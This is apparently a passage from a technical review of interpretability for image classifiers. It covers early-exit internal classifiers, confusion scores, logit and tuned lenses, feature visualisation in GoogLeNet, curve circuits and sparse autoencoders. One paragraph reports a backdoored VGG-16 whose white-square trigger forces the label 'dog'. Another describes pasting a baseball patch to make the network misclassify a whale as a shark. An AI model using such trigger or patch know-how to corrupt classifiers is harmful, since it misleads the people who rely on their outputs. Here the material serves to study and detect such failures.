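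| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to give the correct class | 24 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Of these, wrong at the output | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |

No classifier was right on the remaining 25% of images. The second row, where an internal classifier was right but the final one was wrong, adds up to 16%, about two fifths of the network's errors. Such cases made up 4% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100.

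If an image counts as correct whenever at least one of the seven predictions is right, accuracy rises from 59% to 75%. This figure is not achievable in practice, because picking the right prediction for each image requires knowing its label. Any seven classifiers that make different mistakes would also show some of this gain. The correct predictions that were later replaced by wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

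The clearest example of a correct prediction being lost in later layers comes from a network with a backdoor. Kaya and colleagues used a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 that classified ordinary images with 92% accuracy, but a small white square in the bottom right corner made it predict "dog". On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output. In the experiment by Murali and colleagues, a white patch instead made predictions settle in the first layers. The difference may be due to the training data, since the backdoored network also had to learn to classify images without a square.

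### Stopping at a confident answer

An early exit returns an internal prediction and skips the remaining layers. In Kaya and colleagues' method, the network stops at the first classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If none does, it returns the most confident of the seven predictions. A recurrent classifier can use a similar rule to stop after fewer ticks. On CIFAR-10, a jointly trained VGG-16 reached 93.2% accuracy with at most half the computation of the original network, which reached 93.1%. With a threshold of 0.8, the backdoored network's accuracy on images with the square rose from 12% to 84%.

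The rule recovers few of the ordinary lost answers. On Tiny ImageNet, the frozen VGG-16 reached at most 60.4% with early exits, well below 75%. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.3 rarely passes the threshold, and a wrong one may pass it first. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) shows this in a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer. Given a plain photograph of a snake and a threshold of 0.75, the model stops at layer 5 with the wrong class.

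### The confusion score

Kaya and colleagues also used the internal predictions to estimate whether the final one is wrong. For each internal classifier, they take the L1 distance between its probabilities and the final ones, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. The sum of these distances is the confusion score:

confusion = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|

Here i runs over the internal classifiers and c over the classes. An example with three classes and three internal classifiers:

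| Classifier | Cat | Dog | Fox | Distance from final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Final | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – |

The score is 1.8. Kaya and colleagues then subtract the mean score of the training images and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. If the mean were 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.5, the normalised score would be 1.6.

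The score can be high even if the predicted class never changes. If all three internal classifiers had given probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each would have predicted "dog", like the final one, but the score would be 2.4. If the final classifier had also given those probabilities, the score would be zero. The score therefore combines changes in class with changes in confidence, and a low score does not mean that confidence is high.

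On Tiny ImageNet, the frozen VGG-16 had an average normalised confusion score of −0.29 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones. Its average final confidence was 0.93 for correct predictions and 0.71 for wrong ones, a difference of less than one standard deviation. Of the 4,135 misclassified images, 228 (5.5%) had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, and 980 (24%) had higher confidence. Kaya and colleagues conclude that the confusion score misses fewer errors than confidence does.

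This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the average is not an equally strict cut-off for the two scores. Suppose nine correct predictions have a confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.39. Their average is 0.93, so a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.95 counts as missed, even though nine of the ten correct ones are more confident. A fair test would set both cut-offs to flag the same share of correct predictions, then compare how many errors each score finds. Another common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random error gets a more suspicious score than a random correct prediction, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Kaya and colleagues report neither the AUROC nor a test with matched cut-offs.

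### Pictures of the disagreement

One set of pictures in the paper shows Persian cats and golden retrievers, arranged in columns by the first internal classifier that recognised each photograph. Those recognised by the earliest classifier are typical views. In later columns the animal is more often partly hidden or further away.

Another set comes from 46 images that only the first internal classifier got right. For some of them, Kaya and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heat maps for the first and final predictions. In a photograph of a banana that the network finally classified as ice cream, the first classifier's map highlights the overall shape of the fruit, while the final classifier's map highlights details such as the exposed top. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant or belong to another class.

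That explanation of the banana is plausible, but only the heat maps support it. The 46 images are also less than 0.5% of the test set, and any set of images chosen because six of the seven classifiers got them wrong will include some that the seventh got right by luck.

### Reusing the final classifier

Internal classifiers have to be trained, and they may learn to find a class that the network itself would not read from that layer. The logit lens, which first became popular for language models, avoids this by applying the network's own final classifier to earlier layers. It suits transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a list of numbers of constant length:

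h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

The final classifier normally receives h after the last layer. The logit lens gives it hₗ instead, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add zero.

In most convolutional networks, the final layer can't be applied directly to the output of earlier layers. The final layer of ResNet-18 takes 512 numbers, one for each channel, but after the second block there are only 64 channels, each a map of 56 by 56. Averaging each map gives 64 numbers, which is 448 too few. VGG-16 has a further problem because, without residual connections, two layers need not use the same channel for the same pattern, even if both have 512 channels.

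Püttschneider and colleagues found a way around this for ResNets. They send a block's output through only the residual connections of the later blocks and then to the final classifier. Where the number of channels changes, the residual connection contains a small convolution to convert it. Their networks were trained with these exits, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a ResNet trained without them. On CIFAR-10 test images, the average loss first fell with depth and then rose, because wrong predictions became increasingly confident in the later blocks. Rising confidence along a trace therefore doesn't show that the answer is right.

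A vision transformer can be studied this way without added classifiers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the final classifier to the class token at every layer of a ViT-B/16. They compared the original network with copies they had trained further on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet photographs. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. After the further training, the correct class also became the top prediction at an earlier layer on average, more clearly for blur than for noise.

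Gao and colleagues do not establish what causes the shift. The trained copies may recognise blurred objects sooner, or the extra training may have made the middle layers' output more like the input that the final classifier normally receives, without adding information about the class. The averages also include only images that the network classified correctly at some layer, and these images may differ between copies.

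### Biases of the logit lens

The second possibility is serious because the logit lens is biased in language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the lens's average probabilities over many texts with the model's average final probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the final outputs of a small model and a much larger one, both from another family, differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In two other models, at more than half of the layers, the lens often predicted the word fragment that the model had just received instead of a plausible next one.

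Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, which the logit lens leaves out. Layers can also represent the same information differently, especially when they are far apart. Image models can have this problem too. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, note that applying the final projection to earlier layers can substantially reduce accuracy in models like CLIP, which match images with text.

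The tuned lens corrects for both effects with a learned translation at each layer, replacing hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ before applying the final classifier. The matrix Aₗ converts the representation, and the constants bₗ approximate what later layers usually add. Belrose and colleagues trained Aₗ and bₗ so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities, not the correct labels. This removed most of the bias. They also ablated the activation directions that most influenced the lens's output, which tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

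The tuned lens's training target can make lost answers harder to find. If an image of a banana ends up as "ice cream", an internal classifier trained on labels is rewarded for predicting "banana", but a tuned lens is rewarded for predicting "ice cream" as early as possible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports a similar criticism from language models, where the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the final answer. Even an unbiased lens, like a probe, shows only which information is present in a layer, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

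### Does disagreement add anything to final confidence?

Recent work confirms that earlier layers are often right when the last one is wrong. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 12 layers of a vision transformer, using 16 datasets. Depending on the dataset, at least one earlier probe was right on 18% to 76% of the images that the last probe got wrong. The lowest figure was for ImageNet, which has 1000 classes, and the rate was generally higher for datasets with fewer classes. This is partly to be expected, since 11 extra guesses are more likely to include the right answer when there are only two or ten classes.

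Di Salvo and colleagues measured how much the logits of two layers differed on images that both got wrong. Datasets with more of this disagreement tended to have a smaller share of errors that earlier layers could correct (correlation −0.77). The researchers conclude that the layers are largely redundant but make slightly different mistakes. The correlation is across whole datasets, so it doesn't rule out that disagreement could flag errors on single images.

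Studies of error detection on single images have found final confidence hard to improve on. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), final confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 on a ten-class task, compared with 0.822 for a score based on distances between features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that most scores computed from an image classifier's features add little to final confidence. One exception measures how unusual an image is for its class after the main directions of variation have been removed from the features. This score uses only the layer before the output, so it does not compare layers.

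Arunan (2026) compared layers of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*. A measure of change from layer to layer was on average 1.9% higher for errors, a small difference compared with the variation between images. A detector trained on such features had AUROCs of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 in three runs, so the second run was no better than guessing. The baseline, final confidence, scored only 0.505, which is suspiciously low next to the 0.923 in *ShiftGuard*, so the detector's reported advantage may come from a problem with the baseline.

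None of these scores is the confusion score, but together they make it doubtful that layer-by-layer disagreement adds much for image classifiers. Kaya and colleagues' result would need to be repeated with detectors compared at the same false-alarm rate and with final confidence included in the same detector.

Language models provide a rough check on whether this is specific to images. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to five models answering multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. The probability of the final answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but then levelled off lower for wrong answers. Wrong answers tended to settle later, but most of the correlations were below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance.

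*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) found that right and wrong answers with the same final confidence still differed in how the activations moved through the layers. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they followed only the probabilities of the possible answers, and the tuned lens is trained to make these resemble the output. It is still unknown whether the more detailed features carry over to other models or tasks.

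### Tracing class confusion to layers

Other displays show which classes a layer confuses, rather than what happens to one image. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, built a tool called Blocks around the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often images of each class receive each label. When they ordered the ImageNet classes by similarity, over 98% of errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts. They also trained a linear probe on a single layer and drew the same matrix for the probe's predictions. Early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output layer did, but only deeper layers separated similar classes.

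For some simple classes, GoogLeNet's middle layers classified images more accurately than its output did. Correct answers were again lost on the way to the output, but for whole classes instead of selected images. Alsallakh and colleagues mention "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar" as classes on which GoogLeNet did worse than the shallower AlexNet. They also used the display to redesign AlexNet, adding branches that made early layers sort images into broad groups during training. The error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. The display was evidently useful for design, although extra training signals in early layers might have helped with other groupings too.

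*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) is a tool that needs no extra classifiers. It reduces each channel to one number and offers three views of a layer. A scatterplot places images with similar activations close together, and a heatmap shows how strongly each channel responds to each image. The third view compares two images by their sets of most active channels, dividing the number of channels the sets share by the number that appear in at least one set. If the sets are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. High similarity between images of different classes suggests that the layer does not separate those classes well.

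Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tested the tool with nine graduate students, using InceptionV3 and 25 photographs of sharks, cats and dogs. Each student used the scatterplot to pick a confusing image, then went back one layer at a time until the confusion became less noticeable. The layers they chose varied widely over the later part of the network, from the module mixed6 to the last one, mixed10. In a later task, using the view that compares active channels, all nine identified the great white shark and the tiger shark as the most confused pair. The researchers conclude that the tool can narrow the search for a faulty layer to a range but cannot pinpoint the layer.

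There may be no single faulty layer. Two sharks can look alike at mixed10 because an earlier layer discarded a detail that later layers needed, and the scatterplot would show only where the overlap becomes visible. The students thought that retraining the layers in their range might improve accuracy, but the evaluation did not test this. It did test ablating channels they judged misleading, which left the model's performance unchanged. But in a separate experiment, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked 74% of channels without affecting performance, so removing a few channels at random might have made no difference either.

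## GoogLeNet: pictures of what each layer detects in an image

A class reading shows which class a probe can predict from a layer, but not which visual patterns the layer's units respond to. Much of the research on those patterns concerns GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition. The network begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine modules named mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Each module applies filters of several sizes to the same input and stacks the resulting channels.

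### Making a picture for one unit

Training changes a network's weights while the images stay the same. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to do this for GoogLeNet. If a(x, y; I) is the unit's activation at position (x, y) for an image I, the aim is to find the image that maximises

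J(I) = Σ a(x, y; I)

where the sum runs over all positions. The basic procedure, also called activation maximisation, has four steps:

1. Choose a unit, such as number 11 in mixed4a.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, which gives the change in J for a small increase in each pixel value.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises J, then return to step 3.

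Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert repeated the last two steps 2,560 times for each picture. If the target is instead a first-layer filter's output at a single position, before the ReLU, the gradient is the filter's weights, so the noise at that position gradually turns into the filter's pattern. For deeper units, the gradient changes with the image.

The target can also be a class. In that case, maximising the logit gives better pictures than maximising the probability, because the probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.67. Lowering the other two logits by 1 each raises that probability to 0.84, although the first logit is still 2.

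On their own, the four steps produce mostly noise. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit but do not occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why these patterns form. Part of the cause seems to be pooling, along with convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time, because both put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which favour more natural images:

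| Regulariser | How it works | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Reduces noise, but also weakens real edges |
| Random transformations | Shifts, rotates or resizes the image before each step | Keeps patterns that still excite the unit after small changes |
| Learned prior | Favours images that resemble the photographs used to train a second model | Looks most realistic, but details may come from the second model |

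For most of their pictures, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%. They also described the image by the strengths of waves of different frequencies instead of by pixel values, and rescaled those strengths so that fine detail didn't dominate. It is unclear whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which picture it finds. Either way, the smooth shapes and natural colours partly reflect the researchers' choices. Each picture shows something that strongly activates the unit, among the kinds of image that the regulariser favours.

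A single picture may also show only one of the things that excite the unit. The first picture for unit 143 in mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then made several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture seemed a better description. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details.

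### From a photograph of a Labrador to its class score

A picture of what a unit detects is the same for every photograph, so it does not by itself trace a particular prediction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined such pictures with the activations for a photograph of a Labrador retriever. Each channel has one activation at each position in a layer. The paper sorted the channels at a position by activation and showed each channel's picture next to its activation. Some of the pictures resembled floppy ears, dog snouts or fur.

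Hundreds of pictures for every position are too many to read, so Olah and colleagues also made a single picture for each position by synthesising an image that produces a similar combination of activations. Arranged in a grid, these pictures form a rough mosaic of the photograph. The grids for successive layers form a trace, with edges in the early layers and more complex shapes and parts of objects in the later ones. The pictures do not show how strong the activations are, so they also made a version that scales each cell by the length of its activation vector.

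To link the grid to the class scores, they multiplied each activation by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to that activation. Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 4, and the "Labrador retriever" logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of increase. Its estimated contribution is 2. For a whole position with activation vector h, the contribution to class c is

h · ∇ₕ logit(c)

which is the sum of the contributions of all the channels at that position. Adding up over positions instead gives the contribution of a channel. In this way Olah and colleagues found that floppy-ear units supported the classification as a Labrador. They applied the same calculation between hidden layers, to find which earlier units had contributed to a later one.

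From mixed5b the calculation is exact except for a constant, because only averaging and a weighted sum separate that layer from the logits. From earlier layers it is an approximation and can be far off. Suppose a pooling step keeps the larger of two activations, 5 and 4, and the logit rises one for one with the result. The calculation gives the first a contribution of 5 and the second a contribution of 0. But removing the first would lower the logit by only 1, because the second would take its place. Olah and colleagues reduced this effect when calculating the contributions of positions by sharing the gradient between the inputs in proportion to their activations.

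They caution that a unit may not have the same meaning in every image and that methods for estimating contributions may be unreliable. They are more confident in estimates between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. The method may also look better on GoogLeNet than it would on other networks, since they chose GoogLeNet because its units seemed unusually meaningful. They did not remove the floppy-ear units to check whether the Labrador's score fell by the estimated amount, so the display remains a hypothesis about how the network reached its answer.

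### Averaging activations over a million photographs

A grid describes only one photograph, so to cover many, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, took a million ImageNet training photographs and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. The UMAP algorithm then arranged the vectors on a plane, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the plane into cells, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesised a picture for each average. They labelled each cell with the class whose logit its vectors contributed to most, on average.

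The objective for these pictures puts extra weight on the direction of a vector. If v is the average and h is the vector that the synthesised image produces at a position, the image should maximise

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ

With n = 1, this is the dot product h · v multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If v = (1, 0), then h = (3, 0) and h = (3, 4) both give a dot product of 3, but their cosines are 1 and 0.6, so their scores are 3 and 1.8. An image therefore scores lower if it also excites units that were inactive in the average.

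The atlas for mixed4c has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. Comparing atlases suggests how later layers combine patterns. For example, sand and water occupy separate regions in mixed4c, and both support the class "sandbar". Carter and colleagues found pictures that combine the two in a later layer, mixed5b.

Averaging can hide important differences. The average of (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), a combination that neither photograph produced. UMAP reduces this risk by grouping similar vectors, but the cells may still be too large, and Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen size can hide important features. Averaging can also make the class labels misleading. If a pattern raises a class's logit by 3 in one setting and lowers it by 3 in another, its average contribution is zero. In early layers, the average contributions are small and the labels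 fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings.

The layout also depends on UMAP's settings, and the same pattern can appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers. An atlas therefore shows which patterns often occur in a layer, but readers can't use it to follow a single photograph from one layer to the next.

### Ambiguous images and wrong answers

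Olah and colleagues built a display that compares two candidate classes for the same image. It selects the mixed4d channels that contribute most to each class and overlays their activations on the photograph. If an image is ambiguous, a reader can see which patterns support each class and where they are. The calculation produces contributions for all 1000 classes, even when one has nearly all the probability, so finding patterns that support both classes does not prove that the network was uncertain.

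Neither Olah and colleagues nor Carter and colleagues measured whether the displays differ between confident and uncertain predictions. The pictures probably don't indicate confidence well, because they mainly reflect the direction of the activation vectors. If every activation in mixed5b doubled, the logits would roughly double and confidence would rise, but the pictures would stay almost the same. The change would be visible only in the version with scaled cells.

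Atlases have been more useful for explaining certain mistakes. In mixed4d, a group of window-like patterns supports the class "fireboat", but supports "streetcar" even more strongly. Cranes and water help separate the two classes. When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a pattern on the shark side that looked partly like a baseball. The same activations apparently respond to both the red stitching on a ball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

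This suggested that a baseball could make the network mistake a whale for a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top class changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the top class became "baseball". They tested several such pairs of classes, using ten patches on 1,000 training photographs for each pair. The patches produced the intended wrong class in about two out of five cases, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each photograph.

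Here the display led to a surprising prediction, and an experiment confirmed it. That is much better evidence than a plausible picture. But Carter and colleagues chose promising pairs by hand and used a single network, and they note that not every comparison yields a working patch. For example, noodles were less effective at turning a frying pan into a wok. The experiment also changed the photograph rather than the suspected units, so the baseball may have affected the network's answer partly through other units.

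### Ten units that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of what individual units in GoogLeNet detect. It argues that ten units in the layer mixed3b each respond to curves at a particular angle, over a wide range of sizes and regardless of colour or texture.

Feature visualisation produced curves for all ten units, even with the term that rewards variety among the pictures. These pictures show only what causes very strong responses, so Cammarata and colleagues also examined how unit 379 responds to ordinary photographs. The unit's activation was above zero in 11% of cases. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle and patches without a curve. Patches with high activations were reliably curves, but those with low activations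 were mixed.

Because high activations are rare, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 adds 0.5 to the unit's average output, as much as an activation of 5 in one case out of ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's output.

That leaves 45% for patches labelled as belonging to the other two groups. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this share to labelling errors and occasional misfires. In support, they synthesised pictures of the mixed3a activations that had affected the unit, which often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. The explanation may well be right, but it is partly circular, because it corrects the labels using feature visualisation, the method they were supposed to check.

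For a cleaner test, the researchers drew simple curves, varied their radius and angle, and recorded each unit's activation. The best drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Filling or colouring the shape made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at a corner had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner, so the units respond to more than a line in the right direction. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since changes in shape that a person would barely notice could move an activation by several standard deviations.

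To test for angle separately, Cammarata and colleagues rotated natural images and plotted each unit's activation against the rotation. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. Each unit's activation had a single peak, and as one unit's activation fell, another's rose. The ten peaks are spread around most of the circle, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves at two different angles, help fill these gaps.

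### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines the weights to explain how the network computes the response, which neither drawings nor rotations show. It treats a curve unit's value before the ReLU as a weighted sum of mixed3a activations, so each earlier unit contributes its activation times its weight. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes how the researchers continued this analysis back to the input and grouped the units in the first five layers into families. Filters for edges feed units for short line segments, which feed units for longer lines and simple curves, and these feed the ten curve detectors. A curve detector has positive weights for line units that lie along its curve at matching angles. The ten detectors use rotated versions of roughly the same weights, so an explanation of one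 covers most of the others.

Researchers call such a group of connected units a circuit. To test their understanding of it, Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of an empty network by hand, based on this account, instead of training it. They gave the original and hand-set units the same drawn curves. The hand-set units approximated the originals across a range of radii and angles, but lacked their tolerance of different colours and textures.

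According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in research on the internals of networks, the circuit has about 50,000 weights, and putting the hand-made units into GoogLeNet mostly restored its original performance. An exact figure would be more useful than "mostly", because this is the only one of the tests that checks whether the rest of the network can work with the replacement.

The hand-built network is much stronger evidence than a picture, because someone who had seen only that unit 379 prefers curves could not have chosen those weights. The result supports a claim about how GoogLeNet detects curves in an early layer, but not about how it classifies a photograph.

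*Zoom In*, an essay from the same line of research, extends the idea to whole objects. It describes units for dog heads that combine units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and units for cars that combine wheels and windows. These would be hard to test as strictly as the curve detectors, because a radius and an angle are enough to draw a simple curve, but there is no comparable way to draw a dog's head. Even one module after the curve detectors, deciding what a unit detects can take judgement. Unit 406 in mixed4a looks like another curve detector, but Cammarata and colleagues concluded from photographs that it responds to the tops of cups and pans.

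### Units with several meanings

Many units do not have one clear meaning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. A display that represents such a unit with a picture of a cat could mislead someone about what is in a photograph that activates it. The unit's contribution to a class score is just as hard to interpret. These units are therefore an obstacle to explaining a network unit by unit.

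A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more patterns than it has units by using combinations of units. Suppose two units represent three patterns:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 alone cannot distinguish fur from wheels, but the two activations together can. The arrangement fails if fur and stripes appear at the same position, because the activations are then 1 and 1, which looks like a strong response to wheels. It works well only if the patterns rarely occur together.

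If this explanation is right, the meaningful parts of a layer are directions in the space of activations, and single units are often the wrong thing to draw. The right directions are hard to find. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed meaningful too, though less often than single units did.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a large number of recorded activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a standard version. If x is an activation vector, the autoencoder computes

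z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂z + b₂

and training minimises the difference between x and x′ plus λ times the average size of the numbers in z. In the aircraft study, x has 768 numbers and z has 8,192, each of which stands for one possible pattern, or feature. The penalty, with λ = 0.01, pushes most of them to zero. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions.

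Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the first five layers of GoogLeNet, training on up to 5 billion activation vectors. Researchers had been unable to categorise unit 44 in the second layer. The autoencoder divided its responses among features for changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts and complex edges. The autoencoder also found curve detectors that no single unit represents. Gorton tested these detectors with drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used, and several filled gaps between the known detectors. This evidence is more convincing than the other examples because it doesn't rely on a person interpreting a synthesised picture.

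The autoencoder split a unit that responds to curves at two angles less cleanly, mainly into three features, one for each angle and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty on activity. The feature for both angles became weaker and the two single-angle features became stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the features depend partly on the size of the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic evaluation.

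Gorton had also trained the autoencoders for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one of each module's parallel branches, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights on the branch with five-by-five filters. The features found earlier were still valid, but training on a single branch must have missed others.

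Work from 2025 moved to later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) covers mixed4a to mixed4e with an autoencoder variant that keeps the 32 largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Its features for mixed4c included poses and general animal features, while many of those for mixed4d and mixed4e seemed specific to particular species. *SALVE* (2025) applies an autoencoder to the 512 averaged channels just before the last layer of ResNet-18, to control the network by editing the features. Editing matters because a feature can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the class. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also treats features as hypotheses to test, but in vision transformers.

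### Circuits without a hand-drawn plan

The curve circuit took experts months of work, so researchers have looked for ways to find circuits automatically. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes removing connections from a network while trying to preserve the function of one class's output unit. The researchers then measured how accurate the output was when the remaining circuit computed it. In the median case, keeping 5% of the connections preserved 85% of the original accuracy.

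Those figures suggest that recognizing each class depends mostly on a small part of the network. Surprisingly, accuracy at first rose as connections were removed, and at its peak the median was 188% of the starting value, with about 13% of the connections left. The researchers think that the full network has to suppress interference between competing pathways. A circuit that works better alone than the full network leaves out that competition, so it does not faithfully reproduce what the network does. This is a particular problem for ambiguous images, where a researcher may want to explain the competition between classes. The overlap between the circuits for different classes ranged from under 1% to over 99%.

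An automatically found circuit may also match the network on the tested images but fail on slightly different ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses mathematical proofs to show that a circuit stays reliable when the input changes slightly. In one comparison on a traffic-sign classifier, a circuit with a proof had 26 channels, while one based on sampled inputs had 35 and was not robust. For one sign and a slightly altered copy, the smaller circuit's heat maps also stayed closer to the full network's. The researchers chose such pairs of circuits to illustrate the difference, so the example does not show how common it is.

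The findings about curves do not seem to be specific to GoogLeNet. In a vision transformer, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found features for colour contrast that combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors, much as in GoogLeNet. Both networks may learn to detect curves this way because curves are useful for recognising many objects and are easy to build from lines. It is much harder to establish whether similarly clear circuits lead all the way from those early layers to a class such as "Labrador retriever".

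## GoogLeNet: do the pictures match how photographs are processed?

A synthesised picture can raise the logit for "tabby cat" through units that hardly respond when the network classifies a photograph of a cat. Such a picture would be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this happens in GoogLeNet, using pictures made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

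### Comparing activations layer by layer

They used pictures for the class units in the last layer, because nobody has to guess what those units detect. A good picture for "tabby cat" should contain paws, fur and other typical cat features. It should therefore activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

To compare two images at a layer, Geirhos and colleagues ranked all the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and computed the correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it for pairs of photographs from the same class (s_same), for pairs from different classes (s_diff), and for photographs paired with the synthesised picture for their class (s_pic). They then rescaled the last figure:

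score = (s_pic − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

If the three correlations at some layer were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, the score would be (0.34 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.2. A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

A full comparison of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the study used ten random classes, ten pictures per class and a fraction of the possible pairs. It left out photographs that the network misclassified, so the results do not cover wrong predictions.

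The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise is unavoidable, because the search adjusts the picture until it excites the class unit, and the last layers are only a few steps from that unit. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in a late layer may result from different processing in earlier layers.

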